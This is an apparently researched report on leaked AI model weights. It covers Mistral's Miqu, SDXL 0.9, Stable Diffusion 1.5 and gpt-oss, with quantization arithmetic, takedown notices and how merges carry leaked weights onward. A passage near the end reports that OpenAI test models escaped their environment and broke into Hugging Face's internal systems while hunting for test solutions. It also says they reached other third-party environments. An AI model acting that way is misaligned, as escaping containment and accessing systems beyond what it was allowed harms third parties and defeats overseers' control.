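miqudev, in *miqu-1-70b*, offered the same model at three levels of compression, in files of 25.5, 41.4 and 48.8 GB. Their names describe them as 2-bit, 4-bit and 5-bit versions. Dividing the size of each file by the number of weights, about 69 billion, gives the true figures:

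- "2-bit": 25.5 GB × 8 = 204 billion bits, or about 3.0 bits per weight.
- "4-bit": 41.4 GB × 8 = 331 billion bits, or about 4.8 bits per weight.
- "5-bit": 48.8 GB × 8 = 390 billion bits, or about 5.7 bits per weight.

The extra bits, mostly for the scales, matter most in the smallest file, which is half as large again as its name implies.

Even the 4-bit file was too big for most home graphics cards, so other users compressed the model further. Nexesenex (2024), in *Miqu 1 70b*, published versions for people with 48, 36, 24 and eventually 16 GB of graphics memory. The smallest lost a good deal of quality. An early version for 16 GB cards scored 78.1 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible ending for a short passage, compared with 88.1 for a 3-bit version. Other users ran the model without a graphics card. One reported doing so on a rented server for $30 a month, with answers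 to short requests in under a minute.

### How outsiders guessed where it came from

Miqudev said almost nothing about the model except that users should format prompts as they would for Mistral's models. People soon noticed that "miqu" could stand for "Mistral quantized". Maxime Labonne, a machine learning scientist at JP Morgan, raised the possibility on LinkedIn, and Second State, a software company, explained the name the same way on its blog.

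The files held better clues. Users in *Arch speculations*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, observed that the model had the same size and speed as Meta's Llama 2 70B, and apparently the same tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens). The largest file, at 5.7 bits per weight, is also almost exactly as big as Llama 2 70B in one of llama.cpp's 5-bit formats.

However, one setting, called theta, did not match Llama 2. Models of this family encode word order by rotating pairs of numbers through an angle that depends on a token's position in the text. The pairs rotate at different speeds, and theta determines how slow the slowest are. A higher theta makes positions in long texts easier to distinguish. Llama 2 models normally have a theta of 10,000 and handle about 4,000 tokens at a time, but Nexesenex found that the leaked model had a theta of 1,000,000 and was set up for 32,000 tokens.

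Meta's CodeLlama models, versions of Llama 2 for programming, also had a theta of 1,000,000. But the 70-billion-weight CodeLlama came out only after the leak, and it did much worse in Nexesenex's tests. With both models compressed to "2 bits", it scored 76.2 on HellaSwag, compared with 86.5 for the leaked model. Mistral was a better fit because in December 2023 it had released Mixtral, whose full name, as Willison recorded it, ended in "32kseqlen", apparently a reference to the same text length.

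People also thought the model wrote like Mistral Medium, the best model Mistral was then selling. This was weaker evidence than it seemed, because anyone with access to Mistral Medium could have trained Llama 2 on its answers, and the result would have picked up the same style. A user in *Arch speculations* suspected the training data had come from Mistral, but couldn't tell whether Mistral had done the training or someone had pieced the data together from questions and answers.

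Before Mensch's statement, outsiders had good evidence that the model was a modified Llama 2 70B, but much less evidence that Mistral had made the modifications.

### What Mensch confirmed

Most of what anyone knows about the source of the leak comes from Mensch's statement, which is only a few sentences long. VentureBeat published the fullest text.

Mensch attributed the leak to an "over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", which, if accurate, rules out Mistral's own staff and outside intruders. He didn't name the customer or the employee, or explain how Mistral had identified them so quickly. "Over-enthusiastic" implies that the employee wasn't selling the model or acting on a grudge, but it is a supplier's tactful description of a client's employee. It is unclear whether the employee was miqudev or gave miqudev the files.

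Mensch called the leaked copy "quantised (and watermarked)". So Mistral had put a hidden mark in the weights before handing them over, presumably because it was worried about leaks. He didn't say whether each customer's copy had a different mark, or whether Mistral had used the mark to identify this customer.

He also did not say who had compressed the model. A user in *Might consider attribution*, another Hugging Face thread, claimed that Mistral had shared a quantized version with some partners, but gave no source. If so, the customer may never have had the 16-bit original, in which case its employee could only leak a slightly degraded copy. If the employee compressed the model, the original was also on the customer's computers and could easily have leaked too. Nexesenex thought somebody had probably made the smallest file directly from a 16-bit original, but Mistral could have done that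 itself.

Mensch wrote that the model was "old" and that Mistral had retrained it from Llama 2, whose weights Meta had already published, to start working quickly with a few selected customers. He added that pretraining, the main phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had finished on the day Mistral released its first public model, Mistral 7B. Mistral AI announced that release in *Bringing open AI models to the frontier* (2023) on 27 September 2023, so the model was about four months old when it leaked. The company also wrote in the announcement that it was "already training much larger models", which supports Mensch's account because Mistral had no leak to explain at the time.

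The leaked checkpoint was probably somewhat newer than this, because it could follow instructions and hold a conversation, which a model usually learns in extra training after pretraining. Mensch gave no date for that training or for the delivery to the customer.

The retraining was probably quick. Mensch wrote that it began as soon as Mistral had access to its whole computing cluster. Earlier in 2023, the company had told investors it planned to reserve 1,536 of Nvidia's H100 chips from September, after building up over the summer. If it kept to that schedule, the retraining took a few weeks at most. Mistral therefore probably lost less than it would have from the leak of a same-sized model trained from scratch.

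Mensch's phrase "distributed quite openly" is the hardest to interpret. He may have meant that Mistral gave customers copies with few restrictions, or only that it had made no secret of the model. He can't have meant that the model was public, since he wrote in the same statement that it was for a few selected customers. In either case, several businesses probably had the files, and an unknown number of employees at each could have copied them. Mensch didn't say how many customers there were or describe their terms. He also had an incentive to choose this phrase, because losing a model sounds less serious if the company had been relaxed about sharing it.

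Mensch mentioned no consequences for the employee or the customer. Mistral also let the files stay on Hugging Face.

### Why the customer had the files

Handing over weights was central to Mistral's business plan, which the company set out in a memo to investors, reposted as *mistral.ai strategic memo* (Mistral AI, 2024). The repost is probably genuine, since *See the pitch memo that raised €105m for four-week-old startup Mistral* (Smith and Lewin, 2023) described a pitch document that looked more like a Google doc than a slide deck.

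According to the memo, OpenAI and its competitors were limiting their own market by keeping their models secret. Customers had to send confidential business data to someone else's servers, possibly in another country and under its laws. They also couldn't inspect a model before using it where safety mattered. Because they could only send and receive text, they had more difficulty connecting the model to their own databases or to images and sound.

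Mistral promised investors that the weights of its models, whether open or licensed, would "always be accessible to our customers". It planned to keep its strongest models for "negotiated access", and to give full access to its best closed model to integrators, firms that install and adapt software for large companies. The early-access customer may have been an integrator, though this isn't clear from Mensch's statement. If it was, the employee could have been a consultant working on other companies' projects.

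The company repeated the offer publicly on the day it released Mistral 7B, saying it would supply proprietary models, with weights and source code, for customers to run on their own premises or in a private cloud. The leaked model finished pretraining that same day.

In the memo, Mistral also told investors that it would release models in stages and make sure that people could use them only for purposes "aligned with our values". This is hard to reconcile with the earlier promise, because Mistral could enforce such a limit on its own servers but not on a customer's.

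By the time of the leak, Mistral was also selling hosted access. In December 2023 it had opened a waiting list for an API for Mistral Medium, a closed model it claimed was competitive with GPT-4. API customers received the model's answers but not its weights. If a careless employee had leaked a customer's API key, Mistral could have cancelled it.

Some coverage missed this difference. Dataconomy (2024) reported that company officials had confirmed a leak of Mistral Medium, but Mensch never mentioned Mistral Medium. The leaked model could have been an early version of it or a separate model trained on much of the same data. Either way, the files came from a customer that had received weights, so the leak is not evidence that weights can escape through a hosted service.

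Mensch later described the commercial pressure behind these arrangements to the investor Gil, in *Discussion w Arthur Mensch, CEO of Mistral AI*. He said many large companies can't easily buy hosted services from a new supplier because they must first complete procurement and risk assessment. Selling through a cloud provider they already use is one way around this. When Mistral offered a later model, Mistral Large, through Microsoft's Azure, it gained about 1,000 customers almost immediately.

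Mistral still deploys models on customers' own infrastructure, as well as through hosted services, according to The Next Web's *Mistral CEO warns closed AI models give providers ‘immense leverage’*.

### Converting the model back to 16 bits

Miqudev's files worked well for running the model but were poorly suited to changing it. They were in llama.cpp's format, which most training programs can't read, and they stored the weights at too low a precision for ordinary training.

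Training adjusts a model's weights in many tiny steps. Suppose a 5-bit file uses a scale of 0.01 for some block of weights, so it stores a weight of 0.03 as the whole number 3. If one training step raises the weight by 0.001, the new value of 0.031 is 3.1 on that scale, which rounds back to 3, and the adjustment is lost. The same would happen at later steps, so the model would barely learn anything. A 16-bit number can hold 0.031 with very little error, so the adjustments add up.

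To get a trainable copy, hobbyists multiplied each stored whole number by its scale, wrote the result as a 16-bit number, and rearranged the weights for PyTorch, a standard library for training neural networks. A user called Alpindale did this first, with help from another user, Ycros. But some of the weights in the new file were laid out incorrectly. In *miqu-1-70b-sf*, 152334H described the second attempt as having its shapes "rotated less wrongly".

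To check the result, 152334H gave the same creative writing prompt to the converted model and the 5-bit one. The two stories were identical for the first 22 words, then diverged but stayed similar in style. This is roughly what a successful conversion should produce, because the two programs do their arithmetic slightly differently. When two candidates for the next word are almost tied, that difference can change which one is chosen, which then changes the rest of the story.

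The conversion could not recover the digits lost in rounding, so the converted file holds no more information than the 5-bit one, though it is almost three times as large. Labonne called the conversion a "good unquantized version", but it is unquantized only in format.

In *Might consider attribution*, one user told Mensch that Mistral might as well release the original model, since people had already converted the model back to 16 bits several times. Another replied that the original weights were better. The second user was right, though the difference was probably small. Kurt's tests on a smaller model found almost no loss at 5 bits.

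The converted copy was good enough for people who wanted to build on the model. Featherless' *NeverSleep/MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024) gives 31 January as the publication date of a further-trained version, which two users called Undi and IkariDev made as a quick experiment. That was one day after the conversion and the same day as Mensch's statement.

### How good the model was

The model attracted attention because of its test scores. TechBriefly (2024) reproduced a 30 January post by a user called N8 Programs, who had run the 4-bit file through EQ-Bench, a test of how well models judge emotions in written dialogue. The model scored 83.5, higher than Mistral Medium and every other model except GPT-4.

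N8 Programs argued that EQ-Bench was a good guide to general ability because its scores correlated at 0.97 with those on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. But even with a strong correlation across many models, a single model's score can be unrepresentative, and the leaked model did less well on other tests. A user called Anton found that it scored just below Mistral Medium on MT-Bench, which grades conversations, and reported that it solved about 61% of the programming problems in HumanEval.

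The converted version scored 74.0% on MMLU in 152334H's own run and 75.5% on Hugging Face's public leaderboard. It correctly answered 94% of the questions on high-school government and politics but only 41% of those on abstract algebra, where guessing would get 25%. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it scored about 70% in one run and 68% in the other.

Users also disagreed about the model. Nexesenex, a French speaker, called it probably the best model of its size they had used, with good French and little censorship. A Slashdot reader who had tried it called it "middle of the road" and said it refused far too many requests. They may have used different prompts or settings, since small changes in either can affect how often a model refuses.

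The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* reported that the leaked model matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open model, in most early tests. The leak therefore gave the public a useful model, even though Mistral considered it old. VentureBeat speculated that Mistral might be training a successor to match or exceed GPT-4, which would have been a "watershed moment". The leaked model itself was not at GPT-4's level. On the harder tests that Hugging Face's leaderboard later adopted, the converted version averaged 28.8, with 10.8 on difficult mathematics problems.

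### Did Mistral leak it on purpose?

Before Mensch's statement, some people suspected that Mistral itself had leaked the model for publicity. An unexplained upload by an unknown user seemed plausible for a company that had released Mixtral as an 87 GB torrent (a file that people download in pieces from one another) and published a full description only three days later.

Mensch's reaction gave the theory some further support. He proposed an edit to miqudev's model page with the comment "Might consider attribution", and the edit went through. Many users replied with jokes and praise, and several called the affair a public relations win. Mensch also ended his statement by telling people to "stay tuned" for Mistral's newer work.

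The theory that Mistral leaked the model for publicity still has problems. Mistral released Mixtral under its own name, with open weights and a licence that allowed commercial use. The leaked model appeared anonymously and only in compressed form, and it had no public licence, so a careful business could not build a product on it. A company looking for publicity had little reason to make its model less useful in this way.

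The leak also hurt Mistral by giving away a model that competed with Mistral Medium, which the company had begun selling only the month before. Mensch had to admit that an early product was built on Meta's work, and he publicly blamed a customer's employee while trying to win the trust of other large companies. If he had invented the story, the few customers who had received the model would have had reason to doubt him.

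Outsiders have only Mensch's word that the employee exists. But his account matches what Mistral had said in 2023 about giving customers weights and training larger models, and a real leak is more likely than a planned one. Mistral could have gotten the good publicity without planning it, since Mensch could see how much people liked the model before he decided how to respond.

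## Which other restricted or unreleased models leaked?

At least two more models seem to have leaked before their owners meant to release them. Stability AI's image generator SDXL 0.9 leaked in July 2023, while its licence still allowed only research use. Around 1 August 2025, files for OpenAI's gpt-oss language models apparently became visible on Hugging Face a few days before the models launched. Runway's publication of Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022 counts as a leak only if Stability AI had the right to stop it.

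| | SDXL 0.9 | gpt-oss | Stable Diffusion 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | July 2023 | About 1 August 2025 | 20 October 2022 |
| Intended audience | Approved researchers | The public, from 5 August | Disputed between the partners |
| Distribution channel | Probably the gated release on Hugging Face | Probably OpenAI's own storage on Hugging Face | A co-developer |
| Time from first sharing to leak | One to five weeks | Unknown | Does not apply |
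| Owner's response | Asked Hugging Face to get copies removed | Acknowledged only that "details" had leaked | Stability AI asked for a takedown, then withdrew the request |

### SDXL 0.9

Stability AI announced SDXL 0.9, the successor to its earlier Stable Diffusion models, in late June 2023. Most people could use it only through hosted services. It appeared first on the company's Clipdrop website and was due to reach its API and DreamStudio app on 26 June. Researchers could apply for the weights on Hugging Face if they logged in with an academic email address. Stability AI said it would limit the model to research for a short time while it collected feedback and refined it, then openly release version 1.0 in mid-July.

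Even the announcement seems to have come out too early. Engadget's *The next version of Stable Diffusion won't produce spaghetti hands* relied on a blog post in which Stability AI said the model was coming to Clipdrop "soon". The company deleted that post and later put up a version saying the model was available "today".

Researchers could apply for two models. The base model, with 3.5 billion weights, makes a picture, and the refiner then adds finer detail. Together they have 6.6 billion weights. At 16 bits (two bytes) per weight, that is 13.2 GB, which takes about 18 minutes to download at 100 megabits per second. The original Stable Diffusion would have been about 2 GB at the same precision.

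Although SDXL was much larger, it still ran on an ordinary gaming computer. Stability AI specified 16 GB of RAM and an Nvidia graphics card with at least 8 GB of memory. The base model takes up 7 GB at 16-bit precision, so it just fits on such a card if the computer loads the two models one at a time. Stability AI also promised to make the code for running them public on GitHub, so, as in August 2022, outsiders lacked only the weights.

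The leak came about one to five weeks after researchers first got access. The research release began in late June, and the leak happened in July, no later than the 26th, when Stability AI released SDXL 1.0 to everyone.

It isn't clear who leaked the model. An approved applicant is the obvious suspect, since outsiders were supposed to get the files only through the research release. Asking applicants for an academic email address was a weak safeguard, because most students have one. But Stability AI's staff also had the weights, as did Hugging Face, which hosted them. Stability AI also planned to bring the model to other image services, including NightCafe. NightCafe's staff could have leaked the model only if NightCafe ran it on its own servers.

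At Stability AI's request, Hugging Face staff member multimodalart told a user in *Legal issue(s)* to remove SDXL files from a repository that also contained other models. Multimodalart asked for a "force-push", which overwrites a repository's history. These repositories keep earlier versions, so someone may still be able to retrieve a file after an ordinary deletion. Hugging Face said it would make the whole repository private until the leaked model was gone. The user replied that they had deleted the folder, without mentioning the history, and multimodalart closed the case.

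Nobody in that exchange gave the model's version number, but it was almost certainly 0.9 or another test version, since anyone could legally share 1.0 after its release. Hugging Face took no position on who was right. It referred to Stability AI's "alleged intellectual property" in its message and acted under its own content policy.

In 2023, the company responded more firmly than it had in August 2022, when the public licence soon covered the older checkpoints too. It promised an open release only for version 1.0, and the licence for 0.9 allowed research but not commercial use. A business that built on the leaked files therefore could not rely on the 1.0 release to make its product legal.

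The leak probably did little lasting damage, because a better version was free within weeks. It may have mainly hurt hobbyists who trained derivative models on 0.9 and then had to redo the work for 1.0. SDXL 1.0 came out about ten days later than planned, but Stability AI had said from the start that the mid-July date was unconfirmed, so the delay isn't evidence that the leak disrupted its plans.

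### Runway and Stable Diffusion 1.5

On 20 October 2022, Runway, a partner of Stability AI, published Stable Diffusion 1.5 on its own Hugging Face page. Stability AI called the release a leak of its intellectual property and asked Hugging Face to remove the model. Cristóbal Valenzuela, Runway's chief executive, replied publicly that there had been no breach. He said that Patrick Esser of Runway and Robin Rombach of LMU Munich had developed Stable Diffusion, and he thanked Stability AI for donating the computing power to retrain it. Stability AI soon withdrew its request.

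Runway had a good case. The licence of August 2022 named both men among the copyright holders, and it let anyone train the published checkpoints further and share the results. Runway's version 1.5 was made this way, starting from v1-2, the same public checkpoint as version 1.4, and training for another 595,000 steps instead of 225,000. Anyone with enough computing power could have made a very similar model and published it without asking either company.

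Stability AI's claim rested mostly on having paid for the computing. Whether that gave it the right to withhold the finished model depended on what it had agreed with the developers. Daniel Jeffries, Stability AI's chief information officer, wrote at the time that the company was taking longer over the release because regulators and the public wanted it to do more against illegal and harmful uses.

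The following July, Brooks (2023) testified to the US Senate on behalf of Stability AI that the company "took over the exclusive development of Stable Diffusion" in 2022. If this happened before 20 October, Runway may have had no right to release a new version. But Brooks gave only the year, and he was presenting Stability AI's account of the arrangement. Taking over a project's future development also doesn't necessarily give a company control over versions that others have already helped make.

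Runway's release was therefore probably not a leak. Stability AI withdrew its takedown request, which also suggests this, though it may have done so for other reasons. The company already faced an angry reaction that month over its treatment of AUTOMATIC1111 and the volunteers on Reddit, and a public fight with a co-developer over an open model would have made this worse.

Even so, the effect on Stability AI was much like that of a leak. The company had wanted more time before the public got the weights, but it lost that time because another organisation had a full copy and disagreed about who could publish it.

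### OpenAI's gpt-oss models

The gpt-oss case is the reverse of this, since OpenAI was the sole owner and intended to give everyone the weights a few days later. On 5 August 2025, it released gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) described the release as an attempt to get off the "wrong side of history" while keeping the company's most valuable intellectual property secret.

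Around 1 August, screenshots of Hugging Face repositories with gpt-oss in their names began to circulate. Ryan Daws reported that the repositories had since disappeared, in an article republished by TAO Daily as *Leak suggests OpenAI’s open-source AI model release is imminent*. By then people had also obtained a configuration file, a short text file with the dimensions a program needs to load a model. AI News, a daily digest of online discussion, listed many of the file's settings in *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think finally ships* (2025).

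The file described a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many small networks called experts and uses only a few of them for each token. This one had 36 layers with 128 experts in each, of which it would use four at a time. Outsiders could work out most of the model's size from these numbers. The file gave a width of 2,880 both for the signals entering an expert and for those inside it, and an expert of the usual design consists of three tables of weights. The sums are:

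- One expert: 3 × 2,880 × 2,880 = about 24.9 million weights.
- All experts: 24.9 million × 128 × 36 = about 115 billion weights.
- Experts used for one token: 24.9 million × 4 × 36 = about 3.6 billion weights.

The leaked configuration was plainly genuine. OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), listed 117 billion weights for the whole model, with 5.1 billion used for each token. These totals include the parts outside the experts, so they fit the leaked file well. The file also combined a starting context length of 4,096 tokens with a scaling factor of 32, which gives 131,072 tokens, the 128k that OpenAI later announced.

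With the configuration alone, people could estimate how much memory gpt-oss would need and how fast it would run, but they needed the weights to run it. The evidence that anyone downloaded the weights is much weaker.

The weights seem to have been on the site. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced on frontpage, one user read the larger model's size off a screenshot as about 65 GB, which works out to 4.4 bits for each of its 117 billion weights. OpenAI later published the models in MXFP4, a format that uses roughly four bits per weight, so the size in the screenshot was right. Many people doubted this detail before the launch. A popular Reddit post denied that OpenAI had trained the model at such low precision, and commenters dismissed the claim as hype.

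It is less certain that the weights reached anyone. AI News summarised a Reddit discussion that mentioned a user who had managed to get the 120B weights, but this is a secondhand report of an anonymous claim. A 65 GB download takes almost an hour and a half on a home connection of 100 megabits per second, but under a minute on a rented server with a connection a hundred times faster, so someone quick and well equipped could have downloaded the weights in time. Most people were too late, including a Hacker News user who asked where to download the model now that it was no longer on Hugging Face. Nobody in the thread offered a copy.

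Daws observed that the accounts "feature OpenAI team members", which is the best evidence of who uploaded the files. This suggests that OpenAI's own staff uploaded them while preparing the launch, and that someone made them visible by mistake. Reddit users also suspected a temporary internal error. OpenAI hasn't confirmed any of this or named an employee.

Partners are another possible source, because many were involved before the launch. AI Sweden, the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake had been trying out uses for the models, including hosting them on their own premises and fine-tuning them. OpenAI also named 14 hosting services and software projects as pre-launch partners, and four chip makers it had worked with to make the models run well on their hardware. Not all of these needed the weights, but many probably had them. Any of their employees could have passed on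 a copy or a link, and one Hacker News user wondered whether somebody bound by a confidentiality agreement had done so. That would explain how outsiders found the repositories, but not why OpenAI staff belonged to the accounts.

OpenAI more likely exposed the files by mistake, though others on Hacker News thought it had done so "accidentally on purpose" to build excitement. A leak would have been an easy way to get attention, and this one got a lot. But the account names were code names with no reference to OpenAI, which makes more sense if the staff were trying to keep the files inconspicuous.

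OpenAI treated the leak as a joke. Its launch announcement included a demonstration in which someone told gpt-oss-120b that "some details about you have leaked onto the internet" and asked how many experts it had per layer. The model searched the web dozens of times and found the answer, 128, in an article. It quoted a sentence identical to one in AI News' summary of the leak. OpenAI referred only to leaked details, never to leaked weights.

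The company could joke because it was about to release the files under a permissive licence. The same mistake a few months earlier might have mattered more. Before deciding to release the models, OpenAI fine-tuned the larger one on biology and cybersecurity data, as an attacker might, to see how dangerous it could become. The modified versions stayed below the level that OpenAI classes as "high" capability, which informed its decision to publish. If the weights had leaked before the tests were finished and the results had been bad, cancelling the launch would not have got them back.

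### Hugging Face as a point of failure

Hugging Face hosted the gated releases of Stable Diffusion and SDXL 0.9, the anonymous upload of Mistral's model and, apparently, OpenAI's files in the days before the gpt-oss launch. Developers use Hugging Face because their audience is already there, so its servers hold unreleased and restricted models from many other companies.

These developers can expose weights through their own mistakes, as probably happened with gpt-oss, but they also depend on Hugging Face's security. Files in a private or gated repository are protected only by the site's servers, which block downloads by anyone without access. Someone who breaks into those servers may be able to bypass this check, however carefully the developer has vetted applicants.

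In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing with deliberately reduced safeguards escaped from their test environment and got into Hugging Face's internal systems while looking for the solutions to the test, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*. The Record reported that Hugging Face had found that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, and was still checking whether they had reached partner or customer data. In late August, Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) covered OpenAI's own technical report, which said that the company had missed several warning signs before the break-in and that its agents had also accessed other third-party environments.

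Press reports on the breach do not say that anyone copied private or gated weights. Hugging Face said early on that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models, but this doesn't rule out copying of private models, since copying a model doesn't change it.

The intruders' aims may have protected the weights as much as any defence did. In an interview relayed by Tom's Hardware, Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf said the intruder had been browsing cybersecurity datasets instead of looking for things a human attacker could sell. An unreleased model from a major developer would be one of a human thief's main targets.

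Developers can limit this risk by uploading a model as late as possible. A file the size of gpt-oss-120b takes only minutes to upload on a fast connection, but the companies that will run the model on launch day need days to test it for faults beforehand. To do that, they need either the files or access to a server that has them.

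## Could the owners get leaked models back?

None of the owners got a leaked model back. NovelAI sent removal requests to several websites and may have slowed the spread of its image models a little. Mistral didn't try. Hobbyists soon built new models out of the leaked ones, so removing the original files would no longer have been enough.

### NovelAI's takedown notices

Anlatan, the company behind NovelAI, relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing material. A website that complies promptly generally avoids liability for what its users posted, so most sites remove the material without investigating the claim.

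The earliest known notices went to Google on 12 November 2022, five weeks after the breach. They concerned notebooks on Google's Colab service that distributed the leaked checkpoints. According to the copies in *anything-v3.0 DMCA著作権法侵害の疑い*, Anlatan complained that Google's form wouldn't accept a Colab address. Each notice listed a single Google Drive link instead.

Anlatan's notice to Hugging Face followed on 22 November and is one of only five entries for 2022 in Hugging Face's public collection. Another, dated 20 October, is from Stability AI and is presumably the request over Stable Diffusion 1.5 that the company withdrew.

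In a more ambitious notice to GitHub on 30 November, Anlatan (2022) asked for the removal of an entire project along with 23 forks, which are linked copies made by other users. GitHub treats each fork as a separate project, so Anlatan had to find and list each one. Sixteen of the forks had "NovelAI" in their names, while the original and the other seven had the vaguer "ImageAI". A fork normally keeps the name the project had when it was copied, so most users probably made their copies before the owner renamed the project, perhaps to attract less attention.

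It is unclear how much GitHub removed. Under GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy*, users may get a chance to make changes before the site disables anything, and they can contest a removal afterwards. GitHub said it had contacted at least some of the project owners, but did not say which projects it then disabled. A project owner might have satisfied Anlatan by deleting the copied code and the download links.

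Even if GitHub had removed all 24 projects, the weights would have stayed online, because Anlatan's complaint was about the project's links to them. The notices to Google were similarly limited, since closing a notebook made the model harder to use for people without a graphics card but did not remove copies from people's own computers.

### Faster takedowns for Claude Code

Anthropic had more success with takedowns in 2026, after an update exposed the source code of its programming tool, Claude Code. No weights leaked, but the case shows how much a large company can get removed quickly. GitHub received Anthropic's notice late on a Tuesday, and by Wednesday morning it had taken down more than 8,000 projects.

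That number is misleading, though. According to Briefly's *Anthropic says its leak-focused DMCA effort unintentionally hit legit GitHub forks*, the notice focused on one project and nearly 100 named forks, but GitHub removed more than 80 projects for each fork listed. Many programmers complained that they had lost projects containing no leaked code. Anthropic then asked GitHub to limit the removals to the 96 forks it had listed, and Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, said the extra removals were "not intentional". Some of the extra projects may also have contained leaked code, but nobody seems to have counted how many.

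Programmers had also rewritten the tool in their own code, and those versions stayed up. Copyright protects how a program is written, not what it does, so a genuine rewrite is hard to remove. Rewriting a model's weights in this way would require paying to train a new model. Altering the weights is cheap, though, and causes owners a different problem.

### Mistral's decision to leave the files up

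Mistral could have sent Hugging Face a takedown notice as soon as it recognised its model. Instead, Arthur Mensch proposed his "Might consider attribution" edit, which VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model nearing GPT-4* called hilarious. The Decoder reported that Mistral appeared to have no plans to remove the model. About a year later, all three files were still on miqudev's page, which had 982 likes.

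In *Ethical issue(s)*, a Hugging Face discussion thread, one user wanted the leaked model removed, arguing that leaving it up would set a dangerous precedent and discourage other organisations from sharing their work. The replies were mostly hostile. One person promised to upload the model again if it was removed, and another said they were already sharing it by torrent. Someone else asked Hugging Face to check with Mistral before removing anything, since Mistral didn't seem to mind.

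These replies suggest that a takedown would have achieved little. By the time Mensch confirmed the leak, people had converted and compressed the files in several ways. A takedown would also have annoyed the developers who had made Mistral's open models popular. In *Might consider attribution*, one user predicted that the people who used and adapted the model would become the company's best ambassadors.

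Leaving the files up also had drawbacks. Some users took it as a reason to ask for more, including the full-precision original. Another user was furious with those users, pointing out that Mistral had let a stolen model stay online when a game developer would have sent takedown notices and possibly sued. Mistral never said that anyone could use the model, but leaving it online made it harder for the company to object later to people who had reasonably concluded that it wouldn't object.

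### What fine-tuning adds to a leaked model

Most of the new models came from 152334H's 16-bit conversion of Mistral's model, which hobbyists call Miqu. ShinojiResearch fine-tuned a typical one, *Senku-70B-Full*, for about 3,500 steps on SlimOrca, a public collection of questions and answers.

This training left the leaked weights as they were and learned a correction to add to them. One of the model's tables of weights measures 8,192 × 8,192, which is about 67 million numbers. The correction to it comes from multiplying two much thinner tables:

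- The first is 8,192 × 32 and the second is 32 × 8,192.
- Each holds 262,144 numbers, so together they hold 524,288.
- That is 0.8% as many as in the original table.

Adding the correction changes every number in the large table, but usually only slightly. Senku scored 75.2% on the exam questions in MMLU, compared with 75.5% for the conversion. It scored slightly higher on the emotion test EQ-Bench, with 85.1 against 83.5 for the 4-bit leaked file.

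ShinojiResearch published the correction both as a small separate file and already added to a full-sized model. The small file contains none of Mistral's weights, so Mistral would have had trouble calling it a copy. But it is useless without the leaked model, Miqu, which users have to get somewhere else.

### How a merge passes the weights on

Merging is cheaper still, because it needs no training. The simplest method is a weighted average. If *t* is the share given to the other model, each new weight is:

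merged weight = (1 − *t*) × leaked weight + *t* × other weight

Suppose a leaked weight is 0.030, the matching weight in another model is 0.050, and *t* is 0.3. The merged weight is 0.7 × 0.030 + 0.3 × 0.050 = 0.021 + 0.015 = 0.036. Merging works only if the two models have the same layout, and it works best if they share an ancestor, because weights in matching positions then tend to have similar functions. Miqu descended from Llama 2, so hobbyists had many models to merge it with.

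The new file holds 0.036 where the leaked one held 0.030. A website can block exact copies of a file by comparing digital fingerprints, which are short codes calculated from a file's contents, but changing a single number produces a completely different fingerprint. Finding the merge therefore requires knowing about it or analysing the weights.

Yet anyone who has the other model and knows *t* can recover the leaked weight by reversing the sum: (0.036 − 0.015) ÷ 0.7 = 0.030. A merge with a published recipe is therefore nearly a backup of the leaked model, apart from small rounding errors. If someone merges the result equally with an unrelated third model, the leaked share falls from 70% to 35%, and it halves again with each further merge of that kind.

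In practice, the share fell much more slowly. In *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.0 GPTQ32G*, sophosympatheia published the recipe for a merge of Miqu with Midnight Rose, a storytelling model. The value of *t* was 0 in the first and last layers, rose to 0.5 in the middle, and averaged about 0.23. Miqu therefore supplied roughly three quarters of the mix, and about 16 of the 80 layers were exact copies of the converted leak. These shares are approximate because the recipe used SLERP, which moves between the two models along an arc instead of a straight line. sophosympatheia had tried recipes with more Midnight Rose and concluded that it was better to favour Miqu.

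Later merges mostly combined Miqu with its own descendants, which hardly diluted it at all. sophosympatheia, in *Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5*, joined the first version to Tess, another fine-tuned Miqu, and used the converted leak as the base for the calculation. Undi and IkariDev, in *MiquMaid v3*, merged six models, including the first Midnight Miqu and their own earlier MiquMaids. The main line of descent looks like this:

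| Model | Published in 2024 | Made from | Licence label |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiquMaid v1 | 31 January | Fine-tuned Miqu | Non-commercial |
| Senku | 6 February | Fine-tuned Miqu | Public domain, for the maker's changes |
| Midnight Miqu v1.0 | 29 February | Miqu and Midnight Rose | "Other", with a warning to keep to personal use |
| Midnight Miqu v1.5 | 11 March | Midnight Miqu v1.0 and Tess | "Other", with the same warning |
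| MiquMaid v3 | 4 April | Six models derived from Miqu | Non-commercial |

The dates are from the hosting company's listings: Featherless' *MiquMaid-v1-70B* (2024), *Senku-70B-Full*, *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.0*, *Midnight-Miqu-70B-v1.5* and *MiquMaid-v3-70B*.

Each of these is a complete model that runs without the original file. If Mistral had got miqudev's page removed in April 2024, all five would have kept working. Mistral would have had to find and report every one, along with the compressed versions other people had made. It could have found many of them easily, but only because their makers named the leaked model on their pages.

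Some derivatives barely changed the weights. In *miqu-1-103b-GGUF*, wolfram made a larger model by stacking three overlapping sections of Miqu (layers 1 to 40, 21 to 60 and 41 to 80). The result has 120 layers and 103 billion weights, with Miqu's middle 40 layers appearing twice. Before compression, every weight was an exact copy from the converted leak.

Loss of interest has probably limited the use of these models more than any legal threat has. In August 2026, wolfram's compressed version was still on Hugging Face, but it had been downloaded only 28 times in the previous month. Some businesses still offer the more popular derivatives. Puter, for example, advertises Midnight Miqu 70B v1.5 as a hosted service and openly describes it as built from leaked Mistral weights.

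### The weaker evidence about Anything V3

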